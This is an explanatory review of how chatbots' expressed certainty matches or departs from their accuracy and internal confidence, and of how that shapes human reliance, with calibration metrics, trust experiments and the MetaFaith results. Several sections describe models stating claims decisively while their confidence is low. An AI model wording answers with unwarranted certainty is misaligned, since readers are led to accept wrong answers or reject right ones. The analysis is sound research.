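# How mismatched expressions of certainty distort trust in AI-generated answers

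## What an answer's expressed certainty is, and what it should match

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge collections of it. People ask chatbots for facts, and every answer comes with some indication, deliberate or not, of how sure readers should be of it. Readers may accept wrong answers if this indication is too strong, or reject right ones if it is too weak.

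Suppose somebody asks for the capital of Mauritania. The reply could be "It's Nouakchott," "I'm not sure, but maybe it's Nouakchott," or "I'm 90% sure it's Nouakchott." All three give the same correct answer, but they express different degrees of certainty. The first gives the reader no reason to check. The second gives her a reason, but a vague one, since people say "not sure" both about things they half believe and about things they almost know. She can test the percentage in the third by collecting a hundred answers marked "90% sure" and checking whether about ninety are right.

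### Kinds of signal

An epistemic signal is any feature of an answer, intended or not, from which a reader can judge how certain to be of it. Expressed confidence is a narrower term for the certainty that an answer conveys in words, labels or numbers. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) classifies the words using categories that linguists developed for human speech. Hedges lower expressed confidence and belong to a larger class called "weakeners". "Strengtheners", which include boosters such as "undoubtedly", raise it. Evidential markers, such as "According to Wikipedia" and "I heard", indicate the source of the information and can either raise or lower expressed confidence.

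A flat statement, with no words expressing certainty or doubt, still signals how certain an answer is. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people the openings of replies to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that professed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. So English readers seem to take a plain statement as free of doubt. This may depend partly on the language, since *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports less reliance on plain statements in German and French than in English.

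The form of an answer can also signal certainty, even when that isn't intended. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Fluency may well have the same effect, because a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one.

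Chatbot answers appeal to authority much more often than they give a web address that a reader could follow. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, searched 368,644 answers from real conversations for eleven features, including uncertainty, links, and appeals to research or experts. They detected appeals to an outside authority in 31.9% of the answers and written-out web addresses in 1.33%. A small check put the precision of their authority detector at 0.67, which would lower the first figure to about 21%. Even then, about sixteen answers would appeal to authority for every one that included a web address.

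### Three things a signal can match

People who call an answer "too confident" may have any of three comparisons in mind.

One obvious standard for an answer's expressed certainty is how often answers given with that certainty are true. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a mismatch shows only over many answers. A signal is overconfident when the confidence it expresses is above the true chance of being right, and underconfident when it is below.

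Expressed certainty can also be compared with model confidence, the probability of being right that researchers can read from the model itself. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D as its next piece of text and rescaled them to add up to one. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back. Agreement between expressed confidence and model confidence is called faithful calibration, and it doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) scores it by averaging the gap between how decisive each sentence in an answer sounds and how confident the model is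 in that sentence, then subtracting the average from one.

Finally, an answer's expressed certainty can be compared with the evidence it cites. A real source may support the claim, contradict it, or have nothing to do with it.

A signal can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. In an example adapted from Biswas and Lin, a chatbot writes, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." It gives the same day in all twenty attempts, so the firm wording matches the model's confidence. The notice also lists Friday, so the wording matches the evidence. But the agency moved the deadline to Monday last night, so the answer is wrong. Suppose instead that the deadline is Friday and the model gives Friday every time, but the notice mentions no day. The answer is then true and its wording matches the model's confidence, but its claim to documentary support is false.

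*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that developers should aim for faithfulness because it is more feasible. Matching words to the model's confidence requires only access to the model's own state, while matching them to the truth requires the model to detect its errors, which may be impossible to do perfectly. The paper uses the term "honest mistakes" for cases where the model is confident, sounds confident and is wrong, and leaves those to be fixed by more knowledge. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but the applicant who missed the deadline was not asking about the model's state, and a faithful signal helps her only to the extent that the model's confidence tracks the truth.

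### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that level of confidence. The usual measure of its absence is the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

To compute expected calibration error, researchers sort N answers by stated confidence into M bins of equal width. For each bin B_m, they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of all N answers.

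If a system marks ten answers "90% sure" and six are right, all ten fall in one bin, whose weight is 10/10, and the ECE is |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.3. Ten answers is a small sample, but a system with a 90% chance of being right on each answer would get six or fewer right in only about one in eighty such samples.

If we add ten answers marked "60% sure", of which nine are right, the new bin is off by 0.3 in the other direction. Each bin has half the weight, so the ECE is still 0.3. But average confidence over the twenty answers is 75%, and so is accuracy. The errors cancel in the averages, though a reader who went by the individual labels would be misled every time. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) used average confidence to define calibration in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They held an AI's accuracy at 70% and called it unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident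 when its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, respectively. The twenty answers above would count as well calibrated by that definition.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The common measure is the area under the curve (AUC) that plots correct acceptances against false ones as the threshold for accepting an answer moves. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect score is 1. Guessing gives 0.5 if ties count as half a win. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, although they also treat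 0.5 as chance.

Yona and colleagues use the example of a system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. The label is accurate but useless for deciding which answers to check. A chatbot that opened every reply with "I could be wrong, but" would be the verbal equivalent.

A system can also separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it gives 0.99 to its six right answers and 0.95 to its four wrong ones. The AUC is 1, but the ECE, with bins a tenth wide, is about 0.37. A reader who had learned that 0.95 marks a wrong answer could sort all ten correctly, while one who took the numbers at face value would accept them all.

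Good discrimination is hard to achieve. Yona and colleagues gathered earlier results, mostly from models that are now old, in which the AUC for factual questions ranged from about 0.70 to 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its right answers.

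### Trust, reliance and four outcomes

Trust is the user's attitude or belief about how reliable the system or the answer is, while reliance is whether the user adopts, checks or rejects the answer. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, placed trust between a person's beliefs about a machine and her intention to use it. Workload, time pressure and confidence in her own skill also affect what she does. An operator can trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or distrust a system but have no choice but to use it. Lee and See describe how well trust fits the machine in terms close to those used for confidence scores. Trust can be too high or too low overall, and it can be too coarse to reflect differences in capability.

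Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied terms that many authors still use for the ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They wrote that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms. A hedge on an answer that turns out to be right seems like a mild false alarm.

An answer is right or wrong, and a reader accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table uses the names that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) adopts from earlier work on AI advice.

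| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding (under-reliance) |
| Advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) | Corrective overriding |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI answers, which some studies call misuse or automation bias. Under-reliance, also known as disuse or conservatism bias, is rejecting correct ones. Checking, which takes time, is not in the table because it postpones the choice.

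An acceptance rate alone mixes the outcomes in the left-hand column, and an experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows why that is a problem. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the two assessments agreed. But the experimenters had arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. People accepted more good advice and more bad advice. Since most of the advice was good, researchers who measured only final accuracy could have mistaken this for better judgement.

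*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively and argues that trust scores from questionnaires do not show whether people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

One complication in applying the table is that a reader may already have held the same view, in which case accepting the answer does not show reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a stricter scheme that records the user's own answer first. Over-reliance then means abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer when the AI's is right. This scheme is cleaner, but it does not fit people who consult a chatbot because they have no answer of their own.

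The other complication is that reliance is often judged in hindsight. If a system is right nine times in ten on some kind of question and the reader is right five times in ten, accepting its answers is a good policy, but the one in ten that is wrong will still count as over-reliance in the table. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates reliance graded by outcome from reliance graded by strategy, meaning by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. Most counts of over-reliance grade by outcome, so they include some cases where the reader made a reasonable choice and was unlucky.

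### The claim in three links

The claim that mismatched certainty distorts trust depends on three steps: an answer expresses more or less certainty than the evidence supports, including the system's record of being right; the reader takes that certainty at face value; and nothing later corrects the reader.

Lasting harm requires all three conditions. If chatbots hedged exactly the answers that deserved it, readers would do best to take their wording at face value. If readers discounted a chatbot's "definitely" as they do an advertisement's, the overstatement would do little damage. Whether they do depends partly on why people believe confident speakers at all. And if mistakes came to light quickly, readers could learn how often a given system is right when it says it is "90% sure", as they could with the system that always gave its wrong answers a confidence of 0.95.

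The chain applies to understatement as much as to overstatement. A needless hedge can lead a reader to discard a right answer, and this mistake may be harder to correct. Someone who acts on a wrong deadline will probably hear about it, but a reader who discards a right answer and looks no further may never find out that it was right.

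## The theory of how mismatched certainty misleads a reader

A reader who only wants the right answer can adopt the AI's answer if it seems more likely to be right than her own, and otherwise keep her own. Epistemic signals affect how likely the AI's answer seems to be right, so a mismatched signal can lead her to choose the answer that is less likely to be right. How much accuracy she loses depends on how accurate she is without the AI.

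### A novice and an expert

Suppose an AI is right on 70% of questions. It marks half its answers "sure" and half "unsure", and 90% of the "sure" answers are right, compared with 50% of the "unsure" ones. The reader knows what the marks mean, and her own accuracy is the same on both sets of questions.

A novice who is right 60% of the time on her own will adopt the AI's "sure" answers, which are right 90% of the time. She will keep her own answer when the AI is unsure, because its unsure answers are right only 50% of the time. Half her final answers are then right 90% of the time and half 60% of the time, which averages 75%. An expert who is right 80% of the time on her own reaches 85% with the same policy. Each does better than she or the AI could alone.

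If the AI marks every answer "sure" and both readers still take the word to mean 90%, they adopt every answer and match the AI's own accuracy of 70%. If it marks every answer "unsure" and they still take that to mean 50%, they ignore the AI and do as well as they would alone.

| | Alone | Informative marks | Always "sure" | Always "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 75% | 70% | 60% |
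| Expert | 80% | 85% | 70% | 80% |

When the AI marks every answer "sure", the novice does 5 points worse than with informative marks, but still 10 points better than without an AI. The expert does 15 points worse than with informative marks, and worse than if she had never asked. When the AI marks every answer "unsure", the novice loses 15 points and the expert loses 5. So whether it is worse for an AI to sound too sure or too doubtful depends on the reader.

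Readers may learn from experience how often answers are right when all of them are marked "sure." This lets them correct for bad calibration but does not restore lost discrimination. Once the expert learns that "sure" means 70%, she goes back to her own answers and is right 80% of the time again. The novice learns the same thing but keeps adopting every answer, since 70% is still better than the novice's own 60%. Both remain 5 points below their accuracy with informative marks. More experience will not help, because the word no longer separates answers that are 90% likely to be right from those that are 50% likely.

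The size of this permanent loss also depends on the reader. If her own accuracy is r, informative marks bring her to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0.9,\,r)+\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0.5,\,r)$$

and the best she can do without them is max(0.7, r). The difference is zero if r is below 0.5, since she should adopt everything anyway, and zero if r is above 0.9, since she should adopt nothing. It peaks at 10 points when r is 0.7. Informative marks are worth most to people who are about as good as the AI.

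Even when the marks are informative and the novice follows the best policy available to her, out of every hundred questions she accepts 5 wrong "sure" answers and sets aside 25 right "unsure" ones.

The assumption that her accuracy is the same in both halves matters, because questions that are hard for an AI may be hard for people too. Suppose the novice is right on 70% of the questions in the "sure" half and 50% in the "unsure" half, which is still 60% overall. Informative marks then raise her accuracy only to 70%, the same as adopting every AI answer. Marks are valuable to a reader who does well on the questions that the AI does poorly on.

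The rule also leaves out checking. When a reader can check answers, overconfidence from the AI makes her less accurate, while underconfidence mostly wastes her time. Suppose the novice can look up the truth, but doing so is worthwhile only if the better of the two answers has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. If the AI's marks are informative, she adopts the "sure" answers, looks up the rest, and ends up 95% right. If the AI marks everything "sure", she looks up nothing and is 70% right. If it marks everything "unsure", she looks up everything and is always right, but she does twice as many searches as she needed to.

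### Why people believe confident speakers

Most of this harm arises only if readers take the marks at face value, which is often sensible with other people. Thomas and McFadyen (1995) explained why with their theory of the confidence heuristic, which Pulford, Colman and colleagues later tested in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018). The theory assumes that people express confidence in proportion to what they know, and that listeners find confident speech more persuasive. If two friends are choosing a restaurant and only one has heard anything about the options, she will probably sound surer, and her friend will do well to give way even if she never explains her preference. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that people who behave this way reach the best joint decision, provided they want the same outcome.

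Pulford and colleagues asked pairs of students to pick out a suspect from nine photographs. One member of each pair had a good computer-made likeness of the suspect and the other had a poor one. They could talk but could not see each other's pictures. As the theory predicts, the better-informed students were more confident and tended to persuade their partners. In a later experiment, the effect was similar whether pairs talked face to face or by instant messaging, although the researchers had expected pairs to do better face to face, where they could use tone and gesture. The heuristic therefore seems to work through words. Students with strong evidence also tended to suggest an answer first, which may have been persuasive too. If so, chatbots have an unearned advantage, because they usually suggest an answer first even when their evidence is weak.

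The heuristic misleads people when confidence doesn't match knowledge. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. His confidence also made him seem more knowledgeable and, in the third experiment, affected how many correct predictions they thought he had made.

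*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) discusses another way to read this result. The two advisers always predicted the same direction, but the overconfident one gave a number 15 percentage points higher. They were right in 18 of 24 trials, and in each of those 18 the higher number was closer to what happened. Students who judged the advisers one trial at a time would therefore have found the overconfident one more accurate in three-quarters of the trials. They may have had no particular liking for confidence and just measured accuracy badly. This is still worrying for chatbots, because a reader who judges answers this way will reward overstatement whenever most of the answers are right.

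People also differ in how much they use the heuristic. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is highly certain. But Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy thinking have a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser. Although reflectiveness and enjoyment of thinking are different traits, these results make it hard to say who is safe from being misled by an adviser's confidence.

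### Why a plain statement sounds sure

Many answers contain no word such as "sure" or "unsure", but readers may still hear certainty in them. The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation explains why. He argued that listeners assume speakers are cooperating, and that cooperative speakers avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for, and give as much information as the exchange requires. If I ask when the pharmacy closes and you reply "At eight," I can infer that you have adequate evidence and that you have no serious doubt, since you would have mentioned one. The readers who relied on plain openings in Zhou and colleagues' experiment may have drawn the same inference.

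Under the maxims, a hedge also implies more than it literally says. If the pharmacist herself says, "It may be eight," I will suppose that something unusual is happening today. When a chatbot adds a hedge out of routine, readers may draw the same inference even though nothing supports it.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) develops Grice's contrast between telling and showing. If I show you a seashell in my pocket, you believe in it because you have seen it, but if I only tell you about it, you believe me because I said so. By telling you, I commit to giving you genuine information and claim enough authority for you to trust me. Grice noticed that arguments are different, because their premises are supposed to give you the reason to accept the conclusion. Chatbots often present their explanations as arguments, but a reader who cannot check the premises is still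 taking the chatbot's word for it. This may be why longer explanations made readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study more confident without improving their judgment.

People can be misled in this way without being gullible. Sperber and colleagues argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert challenged this view with experiments that seemed to show that people first believe whatever they hear and reject it only afterwards. His participants read statements supposedly about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star," and then saw whether each was true or false. Those he distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true. But Sperber and colleagues point out that participants had no reason to care whether these statements were true. When other researchers used statements whose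 falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father," the automatic belief disappeared.

Sperber and colleagues argue that understanding a statement requires only tentative trust, which becomes belief if a vigilant reader finds no reason for doubt. Readers can be vigilant about the content, by comparing it with beliefs that come to mind as they understand it, or about the source, by asking whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Both checks look weak against a chatbot. Someone who asks a question because she doesn't know the answer has few beliefs to compare the reply with. Trust in a source ought to vary with the topic, but Sperber and colleagues note that this takes effort and that people often fall back on general impressions. A chatbot that writes equally well about tax law and grammar gives a good general impression, even if it is much worse at one than the other.

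### When confidence backfires

If vigilance works, people should think less of a speaker who was confident and wrong. Experiments with human speakers find that they do.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that a mistake damaged a witness's credibility more if she had been confident about it. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the two experiments. In one, 48 students read versions of a trial transcript that varied whether a witness was certain about when a thief left a room and whether she was wrong about it. Certainty made the witness more credible if she made no error, and less credible if she did. In the other, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident and at first believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been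 wrong about something else that day, they found the uncertain one more credible.

Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) concluded in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* that people assume a speaker's confidence is a valid cue to her accuracy until they get evidence about whether the two match.

Sah and colleagues tested this condition directly. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After making an estimate, each participant received advice from a fictional adviser and could revise the estimate. The adviser's confidence averaged either about 95% or about 30%, and the adviser was either right on all five photographs or wrong on all five. Some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some never learned, and some could pay to find out. The table shows how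 far participants moved towards the advice, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| At a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, people followed accurate advisers much more than inaccurate ones (0.82 against 0.53), and the difference between confident and less confident advisers was too small to distinguish from chance. Without feedback, people followed confident advisers much more than less confident ones, regardless of accuracy. They moved nearly all the way to the confident adviser's estimate, even when every estimate was wrong.

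Participants who could not see the advisers' record were more guarded in their attitudes, but they followed the advice about as much as those who could. They gave confident, accurate advisers a credibility rating of only 3.54 out of 5, compared with 4.41 from participants who could see the record.

Participants who had to pay for feedback bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five when the adviser was unconfident and 0.63 times when he was confident. Feedback cost one lottery ticket, a steep price when the most anyone could earn on a photograph was two. Saving the ticket was reasonable for anyone who believed the 95%, just as it is reasonable for the novice in the earlier example to look up only the "unsure" answers. But overconfidence can then go undetected, because people may be least likely to check the advisers who most need checking.

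The conditions with free feedback also make misplaced certainty easier to notice than it is in ordinary life. If an adviser's 95% were accurate, five errors in a row would happen about three times in ten million, so participants could hardly miss the problem. But if a chatbot's "90% sure" answers are right 70% of the time, a reader who learns the outcomes of ten of them has a 38% chance of seeing eight or more correct, which would give her no reason to suspect anything. Readers never learn the outcomes of many other answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people learned to trust accurate chatbots more than inaccurate ones only if they received feedback.

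### When costless words can inform

Confident words take no more effort to write than doubtful ones. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that the speaker can send without effort or penalty and that the listener cannot verify. Crawford and Sobel published the standard model of it in 1982. Its central result is that how much such messages can convey depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's.

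In a simple model, an adviser knows her own chance of being right, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The listener wants to estimate that chance as accurately as possible, while the adviser wants his estimate to be 10 percentage points too high. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the gap between the listener's estimate and the one they want. The adviser can't credibly report exact percentages under these conditions. If her chance were 60%, she would say 70%, the listener would learn to subtract 10 points, and she would then say 80%.

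Coarser words can survive. Suppose "unsure" means anything below 30% and "sure" means anything above. A listener who hears "unsure" estimates 15%, the middle of that range, and one who hears "sure" estimates 65%. An adviser whose chance is exactly 30% would like the listener to believe 40%. Both words miss this by 25 points, so she is indifferent between them. Advisers with a higher chance prefer "sure" and those with a lower one prefer "unsure", and nobody gains by misusing the words. In general, if the adviser wants to exaggerate by b (here 0.1), N different words can carry information only if

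$$2N(N-1)\,b<1$$

If b is zero, as in Thomas and McFadyen's theory, the listener can believe exactly what the adviser says. If b is 0.05, the adviser can usefully choose among three words, and if b is 0.1, between two at most. Once b reaches 0.25, the listener learns nothing from her words.

Listeners in this model know that "sure" means only 65% on average, so they lose detail but are not misled. They are like the novice and the expert after both have learned what a constant "sure" means. Readers are misled only if they are mistaken about how the speaker uses words, perhaps because she is new to them or because they assume she shares their interests. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years. Buyers discount what he says because they know what he wants. A chatbot looks more like a helpful friend than a dealer.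 The model applies even if the chatbot wants nothing, as long as the process that shaped its wording favoured sounding surer than the evidence allows.

People often face consequences for being confidently wrong. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, argue that confident speakers accept this risk, which gives listeners a reason to believe them. In their experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident person, and were more likely to follow the confident one. When the advice proved bad, they trusted the unconfident one more. A confident adviser also lost more trust than one whom people had followed because he seemed competent. Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, argue more generally that greater commitment makes a message more acceptable, but also more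 damaging to the speaker if it proves unreliable.

This safeguard is weaker for an AI. A doctor who tells a patient something false with great confidence may lose the patient, which gives her reason to be more careful next time. A chatbot may lose a user in the same way, but the loss need not change how it words its next answer. Companies have some reason to fix an AI that is often confidently wrong, to protect their reputations. But they may also replace the underlying model while keeping the product's name, and what a reader has learned about the old model's reliability may not apply to the new one.

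Liability also gives human advisers a personal reason to say when they are unsure. A solicitor, for example, can lose money or her licence over bad advice. A language model has neither to lose, and although somebody may be able to sue its developer, that threat affects the wording of answers only if the developer acts on it.

Readers of a chatbot cannot hear a pause or see a frown, but this may matter less than it seems to. The confidence heuristic worked about as well over instant messaging, and Sperber and colleagues cite evidence that people are bad at spotting liars from their behaviour. The greater difference between a person and a chatbot is probably in the writing itself. People who know little about a subject usually struggle to write three fluent and detailed paragraphs about it, so fluency and detail are some evidence of a person's knowledge but much weaker evidence of a chatbot's.

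### How readers come to trust too little

A reader can trust an AI too little simply because it hedged a correct answer. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, people without feedback moved only 0.60 of the way towards unconfident advisers, whether their advice was right or wrong. People who could see the results rated accurate advisers almost as credible when they were unconfident (4.27) as when they were confident (4.41), and the difference could easily be chance. So a needless hedge probably does the most harm when readers never find out that the answer was right.

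When every answer is hedged, readers may stop noticing the hedges and fall back on their general opinion of the AI. In the worked example, both readers expect 70% of answers to be right. The novice therefore over-relies on the AI, adopting every answer, including the 30 in every hundred that are wrong. The expert under-relies on it, rejecting every answer, though she will have reached many of the 70 right ones by herself. She misses the answers that were 90% likely to be right, which she could have identified by their lack of a hedge if the AI had hedged only its less certain answers.

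One confident error can also discourage a reader from relying on an AI that is generally good. Some loss of trust is reasonable. Suppose an AI is either good, with "sure" answers that are right 90% of the time, or poor, with "sure" answers that are right 50% of the time. A reader who thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI is good should expect an 82% chance that its next "sure" answer is right. If that answer is wrong, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the AI is good to 44%, and the chance that the next "sure" answer is right falls to 68%. A right answer would have raised that chance only to 85%. After the error, the novice, who is right 60% of the time on her own, should still adopt "sure" answers, but the expert, who is right 80% of the time, should stop.

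The expert would need to see three correct "sure" answers in a row before she relied on the AI again, but she won't see them if she has stopped asking it questions. Her caution was reasonable given what she knew, but if the AI is good, she then loses its help permanently. The harm is greater if she forms a general impression of the AI instead of judging each topic separately. An error about a bus timetable then lowers her trust in its answers about grammar, which may be excellent.

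### Predictions

If the theory is right, overconfident signals should make people accept more of an AI's wrong answers, and underconfident signals should make them reject more of its right ones, even when its accuracy stays the same. Neither effect should be large if readers already discount the confidence an AI expresses. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects with confidence labels.

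Overconfidence by the AI should do the most damage to people who know more than it does, and underconfidence to people who know less, as long as they cannot easily check. If experts were immune to the AI's overconfidence, they would have to be using something that the simple rule leaves out, such as the ability to recognise a bad answer.

People who learn how often the AI is right should adjust how much they rely on it on average, and people who don't learn this should adjust much less. But feedback should not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones using a signal that is the same for both. If people did get better at telling them apart, they would be using the content of the answers or their own knowledge.

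The theory also predicts that, in ordinary use, readers will check confident answers less often than doubtful ones, even when the confident answers are no more accurate. Errors in those answers would then be less likely to come to light, which would make it harder for readers to correct the problem by themselves.

The effects of remedies are perhaps the hardest test of this theory. If developers make every answer sound less sure, over-reliance should fall and under-reliance should rise, and which change is larger should depend on the readers. A remedy that makes expressed certainty better at separating right answers from wrong ones should be able to reduce both. If blanket caution reduced over-reliance without making people reject more right answers, this account of how readers use hedges would be wrong.

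## How far models' words match their confidence, and why training pulls them apart

Chatbots can mislead readers by sounding more or less sure than they should. To measure how often this happens, researchers estimate two numbers for each claim in an answer, one for the model's confidence in the claim and one for how certain the wording sounds.

### Reading a model's confidence

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. This probability is a natural measure of confidence when the whole answer is one letter, as in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. It works less well for sentences, because one answer can be worded in several ways. If a model splits its probability among "Nouakchott", "It's Nouakchott" and "The capital is Nouakchott", each wording can look unlikely even if the model names the same city every time. Companies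 also often hide these probabilities from outsiders.

Asking the model whether its own answer is true avoids the problem that one answer can be worded in many ways, because the researcher needs the probability of only one word. But this measures the probability the model assigns to a finished answer being true, which may differ from how likely it is to give that answer again.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's confidence in a claim by checking how consistently the model's other answers to the same question support it. The model answers each question 20 more times, and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compares each claim in the original answer with each new answer. The score is 0 if the new answer supports the claim, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the comparison does not apply. The first model's confidence in the claim is one minus the average score. If 16 answers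 support a claim, 2 do not and 2 get a 0.5, the scores add up to 3 and the confidence is 1 − 3/20, or 0.85.

This method needs only text, so it works with any chatbot. But it takes a lot of computation, and a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it all 20 times. Liu, Yona and colleagues also tried other measures of confidence in early tests and dropped them because they matched the wording poorly. So their choice of measure probably made the models look better, if anything.

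### Scoring the words

The same judge model split each answer into claims and scored each one from 0 to 1 for how decisive it sounded. For example, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" contains two claims, and the second is less decisive.

Liu, Yona and colleagues tested whether these scores match people's perceptions by adding hedges such as "I think" to 300 short answers and comparing the judge's scores with people's ratings of the same hedges. The correlation was 0.665, and it was 0.680 on 800 longer texts that people had rated for decisiveness. The scores therefore account for a little under half of the variation in human ratings, so they are more useful for comparing models over thousands of answers than for judging a single sentence.

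The faithfulness score of an answer with N claims is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence:

$$F = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n)-\mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

Suppose a chatbot tells me that a museum opened in 1990 and closed in 2004. Both claims have a decisiveness of 0.95, but the model's confidence is 0.9 in the first date and 0.3 in the second. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.05 and 0.65, which average 0.35, so the score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. If the chatbot hedged the second date enough to lower its decisiveness to 0.3, the score would rise to 0.975.

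The score also rises if the chatbot hedges both dates equally. With a decisiveness of 0.6 for each, both gaps are 0.3 and the score is 0.70, up from 0.65, but I still can't tell from the wording which date to look up.

Something similar happens when researchers score a model over a whole dataset. They average the scores within ten bands of model confidence and weight each band equally, so that a model cannot score well just because the questions are easy. A model that always sounds completely certain gets about 0.5, while one that gives every claim a decisiveness of 0.5, whatever its confidence, gets about 0.75.

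### What MetaFaith measured

Liu, Yona and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several sizes of Llama 3.1, on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. The questions included trivia, mathematics and problems with no answer. These models are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

When the models received only the question, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, about what they would score by always sounding certain. In many answers they expressed no uncertainty, and their average decisiveness stayed near 1 even when their confidence was very low.

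Even with the best wording chosen for each dataset, instructions to express uncertainty raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62. Every model remained below the 0.75 it would earn by hedging every claim to the same middling degree. The instructions may have made models hedge more without making them hedge the right claims. The weak correlations between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets also suggest this. They were 0.19 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.09 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and −0.12 for its successor, Llama 3.3.

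A model's wording can also match its confidence even when that confidence is a poor guide to the truth. GPT-4o mini's wording tended to be more faithful on the datasets where its confidence was less reliable.

### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

All of this assumes that models should express certainty in the same words people do. But a chatbot could use those words differently, as long as it was consistent. If its "perhaps" answers were always right 90% of the time, readers could learn that.

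Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether the phrases models use to express confidence correspond to consistent levels of accuracy. For seven models and seven datasets, they recorded how often answers containing each phrase were right and used these rates to predict accuracy on new questions. The predictions were off by an average of 8 percentage points on questions from the same dataset and 18 on questions from a different one. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage instead gave an average error of 17 points.

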